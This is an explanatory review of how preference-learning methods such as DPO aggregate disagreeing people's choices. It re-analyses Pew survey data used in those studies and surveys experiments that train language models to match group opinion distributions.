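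Training still produces some set of rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these rewards rank options by Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers an option to a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO. When the rewards fit the data best, no small change to an option's reward can improve the fit. This implies that the option's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against any alternative, so it also has a higher Borda score.

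If people always choose what they prefer, an option's Borda score is its average percentile across their individual rankings. Moving an option from third to second in someone's ranking therefore counts the same whether or not that person feels strongly about the difference.

Two examples from Shirali and colleagues show the effect. In one, 90% of users slightly prefer response 2 to response 1 (rewards of 1 and 0.5), while the other 10% find response 2 offensive (rewards of −10 and 0.5). Average reward strongly favors response 1, but response 2 wins 56% of comparisons, so training favors it. In the other example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium length. Long and short tie for the highest average reward, but medium has the highest Borda score. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, which is still enough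 to rank it first.

Borda scores also depend on which alternatives people saw. For example, suppose two equally large groups give response 1 rewards of 6 and 3, respectively, and response 2 rewards of 1 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average reward and, in a two-way race, the higher Borda score. Adding a third response that both groups value at 2 puts response 1 ahead, with a score of about 0.62 against 0.55, even though neither group likes the third response best. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. The pollster writes the list of alternatives in a survey, so the ranking depends partly on how many similar answers the pollster included.

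Some survey conversions don't even produce the Borda order. The theorem assumes that a researcher picks two options without regard to anyone's opinion and asks a random person to compare them. When a researcher instead counts chosen answers against unchosen ones, people appear only in the pairs that include their own answer. The pooled pairs from one question fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, so training on them ranks the answers by popularity. A researcher gets the Borda order by calculating win rates within groups, averaging them across groups, and giving every pair equal weight.

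The two orders agree if people's rewards scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every option. Shirali and colleagues found that they usually agree in Pew data too. The worst case is much less reassuring. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a training method delivers. It proves a limit below which no method can guarantee to keep this ratio using choices alone, however many it has. The limit is higher when people pick what they prefer more reliably, because their choices then depend less on how much they prefer it. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 73% of cases, the limit is about 1.08. If they do so in 99% of cases, it is about 2.3.

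Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a model whose answers would not lose a head-to-head vote to any other model's, roughly achieves that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward and then optimizes it, can do far worse. Its worst-case ratio is unbounded when the compared options are not independent draws from one distribution. The options in pairs counted from survey answers are not drawn this way, because each respondent's opinion determines which pairs that respondent appears in.

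### The average reward behind anonymous comparisons

No training method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose what they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues prove it for people whose choices are noisy.

One proof starts with any population and multiplies everyone's rewards by 100. It then adds people who are indifferent between all the options until the original members make up 1% of the total. The average reward of every option is unchanged, but at least 99% of the comparisons are now coin flips. With larger and larger multiples, the data approach an even split on every pair, whatever the ranking by average reward. No method can recover the right ranking from even splits alone, because populations with different rankings could have produced them.

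The same thing happens on a small scale in the example with X and Y. A population in which everyone is alike and picks X 48% of the time would produce the same anonymous data as the two groups. But that population's average reward is 0.07 higher for Y, while the two groups' average reward is 0.52 higher for X.

Survey data help with this problem because they identify respondents' groups, so a researcher can estimate rewards for each group and average them. But this works only to the extent that people in the same group have similar preferences. Suppose the larger group, in which 15% chose X, consists of two equal halves in which 29% and 1% chose it. If the researcher treats the halves separately, the average reward gap within that group grows from 1.73 to 2.75 in Y's favor. The population's average reward then favors Y by 0.09. The estimate changed only because the researcher divided the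 same answers by one more variable, and dividing them by another could change it again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no extra data. Their method, distributional preference learning, fits a range of possible rewards to each response instead of a single number. A wide range can indicate that people judge the response by different standards. They tested the method on a dataset in which some comparisons reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method can therefore help detect mixed standards, but it doesn't recover the average.

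### Collecting more from each person

#### Linked answers

DPO underweights strong feelings because the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities flattens out at large gaps. A person with a gap of 10 is barely more likely to choose the response they prefer than a person with a gap of 5. The resulting error depends on how much the gap varies between people, and Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate that variation from pairs of comparisons by the same person. If everyone had the same gap, one answer from a person wouldn't help predict their next, and the more the gaps vary, the more it helps. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favored a compromise response, while a version corrected for this error favored the responses on either side of it, which had higher average reward.

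This should suit surveys, since Pew's identifier links all of a person's answers. But the formula requires the probability that a person would make the same choice twice. Surveys seldom repeat a question, so a researcher would have to infer that probability from answers to other questions. The correction is also only an approximation.

If every type of user judges every pair, an exact method is to train only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because the odds that a unanimous verdict favors X over Y are the product of each type's odds, and multiplying odds is equivalent to adding rewards. Suppose two equally large types choose X 98% and 15% of the time. They agree on X in 14.7% of cases and on Y in 1.7%, and those odds correctly reflect the sum of their rewards. The method discards the other 84% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no exact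 method of this direct kind can use the disagreements.

When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small language model, for simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length text, the method raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. They suggest that fitting a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the results may be more practical. Survey researchers who convert answers into comparisons within each group already do a simple version of this.

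#### Repeated questions

Asking people the same question twice separates lasting disagreement between people from wavering by each person. Suppose two random people choose differently between X and Y half the time, but the same person asked twice gives different answers only 10% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates, here 40 points, measures exactly how much of the disagreement is persistent. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. Together, these additions identify everything in their model that forced choices alone cannot.

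Recovering average reward takes more repetition. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from the fact that a reward gap can be written as an infinite sum. If p is the chance that a person picks X over Y, then (up to a scale factor) the gap is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = Σ ( pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ ) / k, summing over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

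Here pᵏ is the chance that the person picks X k times in a row. One comparison per person gives only the first term, the margin of victory. Ten comparisons give the first ten terms, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as comparisons are added. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right. The more obvious method of estimating each person's gap by maximum likelihood and averaging the estimates needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

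All of this assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, as if they had forgotten the earlier ones. That is unlikely to hold when someone gets the same survey question ten times. If the pollster spaces the questions months apart, people may really change their minds. Platforms that collect votes on chatbot responses also get few answers per person. In an LM Arena dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

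#### Response times

The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) needs only one anonymous choice from each person and the time it took. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. While a person decides, evidence builds up with random fluctuations and drifts toward the option they value more, and they choose when it reaches a boundary. The stronger the preference, the faster the drift and, usually, the decision. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, so it adds to the standard assumptions without contradicting them. Each choice counts for or against an option with a weight that depends on how long it took, and the average of these weighted choices converges on the average strength of preference.

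In simulations, the error of this method kept shrinking as the sample grew, while the error of a method based on choices alone leveled off. The advantage was small on real data, which consisted of 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the direction of the estimated preferences had a similarity to the target of about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone.

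The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they are all equally cautious. I doubt this holds for surveys, where response time also reflects reading speed, question length and interruptions. If older respondents read more slowly, for instance, a researcher relying on the model would conclude that they care less about everything. Adjusting for each person's usual speed might help, but that requires linking their answers again.

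### Priorities that no single comparison can record

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has one definite reward for each option, and that the difficulty is estimating it. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question that assumption. In their model, a person has several priorities, which can conflict. For example, someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare a thousand strangers or their own mother may have strong reasons on both sides and no way to decide between them. If they have to choose, their recorded answer looks the same as that of someone with a mild preference or someone who doesn't care either way.

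In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forced answers could seriously distort what a method learned when people resolved their conflicts in ways that didn't match the method's assumptions, although some measures of accuracy fell only modestly. Letting people report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single response covered both conflict and indifference. This is a reason to keep Pew's "not sure" answers, which can also express indecision, though they include people who don't know enough to say.

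Some priorities concern a whole set of decisions. For example, someone may want harm to fall on different groups in fair proportion. Whom they would spare in one trolley case then depends on who is spared in all the others, and a question about a single case leaves that out. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They prove that case-by-case comparisons contain no evidence of the most strongly inseparable priorities, so even a researcher who suspects that people hold them can't detect them in the data. Weaker forms leave some evidence, but a researcher who analyzes each case separately will misinterpret it, and the person may look inconsistent.

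Flanigan and Si's examples mostly involve allocating resources or harms, but distributional pluralism is a priority of the same kind. A woman who tells Pew that AI is advancing too quickly might still want a chatbot to give each answer as often as people hold it. She can't express this by choosing between "too quickly" and "about the right pace", because it concerns the chatbot's answers as a whole. But a pollster could ask her about it directly. Flanigan and Si propose something similar, asking people to state their priorities, in their own words or in reply to structured questions, and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons.

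## A re-analysis of 19 Pew surveys as preference data

An option's Borda score depends on the alternatives it is compared with, so the ranking that preference training learns can depend on them too. Shirali and colleagues give a made-up example in which two responses swap ranks when a third response's share of the alternatives rises from 2% to 4%. To find out how often real opinions allow such reversals, they analyzed 1,519 questions from 19 American Trends Panel surveys. The paper dates from February 2025 and appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

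The 19 surveys are a mix of recent ones and ones about science, technology, data and AI, so they are not a random sample of Pew's work. The researchers dropped questions with fewer than three options and sorted respondents into three groups by party leaning: Republican, Democratic, and neither or refused. They used the Luce-Shepard model to turn each group's answer shares into win rates, then averaged these over the groups to get one table for each question.

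Pew never showed anyone a pair of options, so neither the table nor the survey shows how often each option should serve as the alternative. In a dataset of chatbot responses, the mix of alternatives depends on whatever produced the responses, but here the researchers had to choose it. They began with a uniform mix, in which every option is equally likely to be drawn, and calculated how far they would have to move from it to change the ranking.

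### The smallest change that swaps two options

Write P(i, k) for the share of people who prefer option i to option k, and q(k) for the chance of drawing k as the alternative. The Borda score of option i is then

B(i) = Σ q(k) · P(i, k), summing over every option k

An option can be drawn against itself, which counts as a 50% win rate. If there are N options, the uniform mix sets every q(k) to 1/N. Suppose that i ranks above j under this mix. The researchers look for the new mix that minimizes the total variation distance from the uniform one,

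½ · Σ | q(k) − 1/N |

while meeting three conditions: j must overtake i, the probabilities must add up to 1, and every option must keep a probability above 0.00001.

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve exactly and quickly. The win rates are fixed numbers, so both Borda scores are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities. The distance contains absolute values, which are not linear, so the researchers use a standard reformulation. They add a variable for each option, require it to be at least as large as the change in that option's probability in either direction, and minimize half the sum of these variables. They repeat the calculation for every pair of options on a question and keep the smallest distance.

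Some change in the mix could alter the ranking in 306 of the 1,519 questions (20%), and the top option in 136 (9%). A shift of less than 0.23 was enough to change the ranking in half of the 306, or about one in ten of all the questions. (The caption of the paper's chart reads "half the questions", which must mean half of the 306, since the other rankings can't change.)

Shirali and colleagues call a shift of that size modest, which is debatable. With four options, the uniform mix draws each one 25% of the time, and a shift of 0.23 could cut one of them to 2%. With five options, it is more than enough to remove one almost entirely. But there is no reason to expect a real preference dataset to be close to uniform. If a language model writes four kinds of answer 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the time, its mix is already 0.35 away from uniform. A shift that large wouldn't necessarily change the ranking,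 because the linear program finds the most effective direction to move in, and a larger shift in another direction may have no effect.

### Why most rankings cannot change

If "good" does at least as well as "fair" against every alternative on the list, its Borda score is at least as high under any mix, because the score is a weighted average of those results. If "fair" does better than "good" against even one alternative, some mix will rank "fair" higher, since a researcher can draw that alternative nearly every time. The minimum probability of 0.00001 hardly restricts this, so the 306 questions include some whose rankings change only under very lopsided mixes.

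Within a single group, the Luce-Shepard model rules out reversals. If more Democrats choose "good" than "fair", the model implies that Democrats prefer "good" to any other option more often than they prefer "fair" to that option. If all three groups rank the two options the same way, the same is true of the average across groups. Two options can therefore reverse order only if at least two groups rank them differently.

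The 20% therefore depends heavily on the choice of groups. If all respondents were treated as one group, none of the 1,519 questions would have a changeable ranking. Party is a sensible choice for American politics, but people of the same party may differ by age or religion on other subjects, and the study would count that disagreement as agreement. Grouping by age instead would give a different percentage, but these results don't show whether it would be higher.

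### The electric-vehicle question

The paper's main example is the question about how likely people are to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), 15% of adults answered "very likely", 23% "somewhat likely", 22% "not too likely" and 28% "not at all likely". Another 13% chose a fifth answer, "I do not expect to purchase a vehicle".

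With a uniform mix, the Borda score ranks "not too likely" first, although it is only the second or third choice of each party group. Average reward ranks "not at all likely" first, which is the most popular answer among Republicans and the second most popular among people who lean toward neither party. A mix 0.2 away from uniform is enough to change the Borda winner.

The shares in the table below are invented, but they add up to Pew's national figures and reproduce both of the paper's winners. The percentages in the column headings are group sizes from the paper.

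| Answer | Republican (45%) | Democratic (48%) | Neither (7%) | Average reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 5% | 24% | 12% | −2.18 | 41.9% |
| Somewhat likely | 13% | 33% | 17% | −1.57 | 54.8% |
| Not too likely | 23% | 21% | 20% | −1.52 | 55.7% |
| Not at all likely | 47% | 11% | 24% | −1.50 | 55.1% |
| I do not expect to purchase a vehicle | 12% | 11% | 27% | −2.11 | 42.5% |

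Head-to-head, "not at all likely" beats "not too likely" by 50.5% to 49.5%. But "not too likely" does better against "very likely", winning 64% of the time compared with 60% for "not at all likely". Republicans prefer either answer to "very likely" by a wide margin, so the two do about equally well among them. Democrats are much more divided, and "not too likely" wins 15 points more of their comparisons with "very likely" than "not at all likely" does. This gives "not too likely" its lead in the Borda score, and the lead disappears if "very likely" is seldom the alternative. Drawing "very likely" 4% of the time instead of 20%, and "not at all likely" 36% of the time, a distance of 0.16, is enough to put "not at all likely" first.

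The paper's main discussion lists only the four points of the scale, but its appendix also lists the fifth answer. If the fifth is included, a fifth of the draws from a uniform mix compare people's interest in electric vehicles with having no plans to buy any vehicle. Leaving it out doesn't change either winner in the invented example, but such an option could matter on a question where the parties choose it at different rates.

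The two winners are also close in meaning. Pew Research Center reports that 38% of adults are at least somewhat likely to consider an electric vehicle, half are not, and 13% don't plan to buy a vehicle. The Borda winner and the average-reward winner are both answers given by the half who are not likely to consider one, and they differ only in degree.

### How often the two rankings disagree

The electric-vehicle question is unusual. Shirali and colleagues report that Borda scores and average rewards rank the options in the same order on most questions, though they don't say how many. They suggest this is because the party groups often gave very similar answers. If the groups had identical rewards, a single Bradley-Terry model would describe everyone, and both methods would recover its order.

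The highlighted examples fit that explanation. Besides electric vehicles, they cover the Biden administration's response to the coronavirus (two questions) and people's opinions of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris (one question each). One would expect Republicans and Democrats to answer these questions very differently.

A disagreement between the rankings counts as an error in the Borda score only if average reward is the right standard. The paper argues for this standard on the grounds that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of the Republicans' rewards should not change the combined ranking. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards meet this requirement, and weighting each person equally gives the average. Judging each option by the group that likes it least does not meet it, because adding 10 to one group's rewards can change which group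 that is.

The argument does not settle which weights to use. Shirali and colleagues call this a social and policy question and say a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The argument also assumes that the rewards are correct. In the Pew study, both rankings are calculated from the same answer shares with the same model, and nobody in the surveys compared two options or rated how much they liked one. The study can show that the two calculations disagree, but not which is closer to what people want, because there is no observed ranking to compare them with.

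### Weights and sampling error

The paper doesn't mention survey weights, which matter for this data. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of Americans Prioritize Renewable Energy, Back Steps to Address Climate Change* (2023) explains that Wave 128, the survey with the electric-vehicle question, oversampled Hispanic, Black, Asian and young adults and used weights to restore their correct proportions. Weighting lowers the share of respondents who were very or somewhat likely to consider an electric vehicle from 41% to 38%.

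The paper also says that 5,101 people answered the question, but Pew asked it of all 10,329 respondents to Wave 128. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) gives 5,101 as the sample size of Wave 127, another of the 19 surveys. This looks like a slip in the text, which alone would not affect the rankings. The group sizes are more of a concern. The paper has 45% Republicans, 48% Democrats and 7% neither, while Pew's unweighted counts for Wave 128 come to 46%, 52% and 3%. The paper's figures might be weighted or belong to the wrong survey.

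A difference of this size can change the result. If the invented example used the unweighted group sizes, "not too likely" would come first on average reward as well as on the Borda score, so the two measures would no longer disagree. The real shares may be less finely balanced than the invented ones, but an analyst would want to check.

Sampling error raises a similar problem. Pew's margin of error for each party in Wave 128 is 2.1 percentage points, and the top two Borda scores in the invented example are 0.6 points apart. Shirali and colleagues report no margins of error for their rankings. Other things being equal, the smallest shifts in the mix will swap options that were nearly tied, so the survey probably couldn't establish some of the most sensitive rankings in the first place. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the respondents would show how many.

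### Questions that are not about preferences

The study treats nearly every answer as an option with a reward, including answers that report a fact. In Wave 128, for example, Pew Research Center asked people how much they had heard about the Willow project, an oil-drilling project in Alaska, and 68% answered "nothing at all". The Luce-Shepard model therefore gives that answer the highest reward, although most of these people were presumably reporting what they had heard rather than a preference. When Pew asked whether they favored the project, 46% chose "not sure" and no other answer got more than 14%. The researchers describe no rule for removing "not sure", so it would probably rank first.

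The paper's five examples all use ordered scales, but the Luce-Shepard model ignores the order. The win rates behind the 306 changeable rankings therefore contain errors of unknown size, and a model that used the order might find more or fewer changeable rankings.

These objections matter less if the aim is to learn about training methods, because the surveys then only need to supply realistic disagreement, with rewards that people might plausibly have. If a developer collected comparisons of chatbot responses from such a population and trained one model on all of them, the mix of responses could affect the order the model learns for roughly one question in five. The developer would do well to record how often each kind of response appeared and to check whether a different mix changes the ranking.

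These are predictions from the theory, because the researchers didn't train a model on the Pew answers. They don't apply to pairs made by matching each respondent's chosen answer against the others.

If the aim is to learn what Americans think, the objections are much more serious, and the original percentages are a better guide than either ranking. Shirali and colleagues would probably agree, since they advise against using trained models to elicit or represent a population's preferences, even when average reward is the right goal and the training method estimates it correctly.

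## Training experiments that use survey options as responses

Several teams have trained language models on survey answers. In the simplest arrangement, the survey question is the prompt and its answer options, such as "somewhat good job", are the possible responses, so nobody has to write new ones. The researchers then compare the model with survey answers they kept out of training.

Most of the scores are distances between two sets of answer shares, the model's and the population's. The Jensen-Shannon distance treats the answers as unordered. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the distance is

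√( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) ), summing over the answers

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales because it measures how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps adds as much to the distance as moving 20% by one step.

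### Early methods for fitting groups

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) used the share of a group that chose an answer as the group's preference score for that answer, instead of comparing answers in pairs. A language model converted each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A separate, small network then learned to predict the scores from the embeddings. In each round of training, it received one group's scores for some questions and predicted that group's scores for the others. After training on many groups, it could predict a new group's scores from a few examples.

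The tests covered 22 US groups and 500 questions from OpinionQA, and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. The researchers trained the network on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and scored its predictions for the rest. With embeddings from Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B-chat, the similarity between its predictions and the real answer shares was on average 7.1% higher than the best baseline's for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. The best baseline for the US groups was a language model fine-tuned to do the same task from examples in its prompt. Without that fine-tuning, a model's predictions for US groups were worse when its prompt included examples than when it had none.

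The test used groups that were new to the network, but the training data included other groups' answers to the same questions. Different groups of Americans often give similar answers, so predicting the average of the training groups' answers might have scored well, but the paper's seven baselines don't include this. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using the network as a reward for training a language model, but they tested only its predicted shares.

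Ramesh and colleagues did train on pairs, in which each country's most popular answer beats a random other. They were concerned that a model can do well on average while serving one country badly. Their group-robust method therefore gives more weight to countries on which the model is doing poorly. The weights add up to 1. At each step, the software draws a training pair at random, calculates the model's loss on it (a measure of error), and updates the weight of the country g that the pair came from:

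new weight of g ∝ old weight of g × exp( η · loss · N / N_g )

Here η is a step size, N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number from that country. The factor N / N_g compensates for countries with fewer pairs coming up less often. The software rescales the weights to add up to 1, then adjusts the model by an amount proportional to the country's new weight. Because each update multiplies the previous weight, the weights reflect each country's accumulated loss. If one country's loss stays 0.5 above another's and η is 0.01, its weight will grow to about 2.7 times the other's after 200 steps.

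Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey items from five countries, ranging from 309 for China to 712 for Japan. Compared with the same training without the weights, the method lowered the loss for the worst-served country, ordered more of its pairs correctly, and narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries that gained weight were those whose pairs the model had ordered worst before this stage of training. But a high loss doesn't always mean that a country is badly served, because a country where the top answer often wins narrowly may be harder to predict.

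The survey experiment used a variant of DPO called identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains the model to raise the log-odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one by a fixed amount, 1/(2β). This keeps the model from becoming completely certain. But the pairs don't include the size of the winning share, so the target is the same for every question. The uncertainty that remains after training depends on β and the model's initial log-odds, and very little on how divided the country is.

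### How DPO loses minority answers

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a country's full range of opinion. One of their questions from GlobalOpinionQA asks how people rate the European Union's response to climate change. In the data, 6% say it is doing a very good job, 56% somewhat good, 24% somewhat bad and 8% very bad, and 6% don't know or refused to answer.

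To make pairs, Yao and colleagues drew the preferred answer according to these shares and the dispreferred answer at random. When "somewhat good" is paired with "very bad", it is therefore the preferred answer about seven times out of eight, so the pairs contain information about the shares. The problem is that DPO starts from a reference model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, on answers in roughly the right proportions. DPO then applies the same proportions a second time.

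If the reference model matches the survey exactly and β is 1, the DPO formula favors a model whose probabilities are proportional to the squares of the survey shares. "Somewhat good" rises from 56% to 81%, and "very bad" falls from 8% to 1.7%. If β is 0.1, the shares are raised to the eleventh power, and the model would produce "very bad" about once for every two billion times it produced "somewhat good".

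Actual training doesn't go nearly that far, but it moves in the same direction. For US opinion, supervised fine-tuning brought Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.12 from the survey. DPO then raised the distance to 0.35. Yao and colleagues also tracked the implied reward gap between preferred and dispreferred responses during training. The gap grew when the preferred response expressed the majority view, but it was negative and kept falling when the preferred response expressed the least popular view.

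Group distributional preference optimization has the model state a position before it writes a reply. One part of the training objective fits the probabilities of the positions directly to the survey's answer shares. The other applies DPO to the replies, given the position. For example, a reply that calls EU climate policy a failure is preferred whenever the stated position is "very bad job", even though the majority view is different. This method reduced Pythia's distance from the survey to 0.07 for the United States, 0.08 for Pakistan and 0.09 for South Africa. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, so the training data includes more than the survey's printed answers.

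Yao and colleagues also print one reply to the EU question from each version of GPT-2 Large. The reply was "somewhat good job" after supervised fine-tuning and "very bad job" after the new method. The DPO version's reply was "about right", which isn't one of the listed options, followed by mostly approving text. These samples are weak evidence and much less informative than the distances, since a model that matched the survey would generate "very bad job" only 8% of the time.

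Recent work with larger models suggests DPO isn't the only cause. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups have different most popular answers, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures of the groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's. On questions covered in training, the models favored the group that supplied more of the answers, and did so more strongly than the data did. This happened after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, whether the researchers used the models' full probabilities or only their top answers. The effect was weaker when training ended with group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method unrelated to the group-robust one, or when the model reasoned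 before answering.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a political lean that a model had already learned. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the lean, but DPO on a balanced mixture left it nearly unchanged. This is expected from the DPO formula, because if each answer wins half of its comparisons with the other, their rewards are equal and the optimal model is the reference model, with whatever lean it already had.

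### What pairs add when the shares are known

These early methods date from 2023 and 2024, and the models they used are long out of date. Researchers have since shown that it is possible to skip the pairs and train a language model on the answer shares themselves. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training part has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answer shares for 22 US groups. The prompt names a group and asks the question, and the model assigns a probability to the letter of each answer. Training minimizes

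Σ s · log(s / p), summing over the answers

where s is an answer's share in the survey and p is the model's probability for it. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. There is no β to set, and the objective has no built-in tendency to favor the majority.

Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on about 500 OpinionQA questions from other Pew surveys. Before training, when the prompt only named the group, Llama-2-7B had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.173 from the real answers, hardly better than assigning every answer the same probability (0.178). Training reduced the distance to 0.106. A fresh sample of the same respondents would differ from the original by about 0.031, so a good deal of error remained. Across four models, the distance was 32% to 46%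 lower than with the best alternative method. The improvement was similar for groups that were not in the training data, and it carried over to 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set gave about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times the full set to reach 0.07.

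An experiment by Suh and colleagues is directly relevant to the pairs that Ramesh and colleagues used. When they trained Llama-2-7B only on each group's most popular answer, the distance was 0.163, an improvement about 15% as large as the one from training on the full shares. When they converted each set of shares into 100 separate answers in the same proportions, the distance was 0.107, almost as good as training on the shares directly. The information in the training data evidently mattered much more than its format. Suh and colleagues didn't test pairs, but pairs in which the most popular answer always wins contain no more information about the shares than that answer alone.

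For printed answers with known shares, pairs add nothing, because the win rates follow from the shares and DPO at best returns the original shares. Experiments by Yao and colleagues support this. When they trained models on each part of their objective separately, the part that used the shares closed most of the gap with the survey, while the part that used pairs was not effective at closing it.

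Pairs are more useful for shaping text because no survey reports what share of people would choose each possible paragraph. In the same experiments, GPT-4o checked whether replies expressed the position the model had just stated. For US opinion, 58% of Pythia's replies did so after training on both parts, compared with 47% after either supervised fine-tuning or ordinary DPO. Later projects such as PLURAL had a language model write whole responses from survey data.

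Ordinary preference training can also make the survey task harder. Before training on survey answers, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308, far worse than treating all the answers as equally likely, because it put most of its probability on one letter. Training on the shares reduced the distance to 0.109.

### Doing without most of the survey answers

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a prompting method that estimates what share of a country's people would choose each answer to a survey question. The method involves no training on survey answers, so it can be used for questions that no pollster has asked. It uses public statistics to divide the country into groups by age, gender and any other characteristics that a language model considers relevant to the question, such as religion or education. The model then invents a typical person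 for each group and several perspectives that such a person might hold. A model answers the question from each perspective, and the software averages the answers, first within groups and then across them.

Wu and colleagues compared this with a method by Cao and colleagues that fine-tunes a model on answer shares. They used 1,191 GlobalOpinionQA questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. The figures are Jensen-Shannon distances from the real national shares, so lower is better:

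| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Fine-tuning on answer shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Prompting beat fine-tuning on three of the four models, even though it uses no survey answers. But the best result in the table comes from fine-tuning, and the worst looks like a failed training run. Qwen2.5-7B was further from the answer shares after training on them than it was with a one-line prompt. The training set was also small, with 730 questions to SubPOP's more than 3,000. A fairer test would tune the training for each model and use more questions.

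When the method combined its predictions for each group into a national answer, counting every group equally did slightly better overall than weighting each group by its share of the population (0.267 against 0.275 with Phi-3.5 on the full dataset). This is odd, because population weights should give the right national answer if the group predictions are right. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so equal weights gave less influence to the worst predictions. Even so, equal weighting would be hard to defend to the people in the larger groups.

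A developer may instead be able to collect some human answers and have AI guess the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to choose which answers to pay for. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, ranks each missing answer by approximately

expected error × priority × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

The expected error is how wrong the AI's guess is likely to be, estimated using several other models. The priority is a weight that the developer can raise for a chosen group. U measures how well the data already represent the person, with a maximum of 1, and ε is a small constant. When ρ is below 1, people whom the AI predicts badly move up the list. In one of the paper's main settings, ρ is −5 and ε is 0.5, so an answer from someone with a U of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equally uncertain answer from someone with a U of 0.85. The group-robust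 method also favors badly served people, but by reweighting data the researchers already have.

The experiments treat OpinionQA answers as true labels. The researchers hide the answers, reveal a fifth of them, chosen by the method, and measure the accuracy of the combined human and AI labels. They report that the method improves accuracy, but they did not train a model on those labels. They ran DPO only on Roleplay, a collection of synthetic preferences. There, revealing 20% of the true labels gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels gave over AI guesses alone. This is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show that DPO works on survey answers.

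The task is to guess what a person told the pollster, so "true" here means only that the guess matches their recorded answer. That doesn't mean a chatbot should give the same answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses 60 GlobalOpinionQA questions to study how AI models change their positions in a debate, and it treats no population's answer as ground truth. It leaves out questions about personal experiences, habits or identity, which a model cannot sensibly debate.

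### What the scores measure

Apart from the Roleplay results and the checks on written replies, these scores all measure agreement with held-out survey answers, not whether people would like the model's replies in a conversation.

Researchers commonly find a model's answer shares by reading the probabilities it gives to the option letters, asking it many times and counting the answers, or asking it for percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. A model might correctly give 8% as the share of people who would say "very bad job" but never give that answer when asked for its own.

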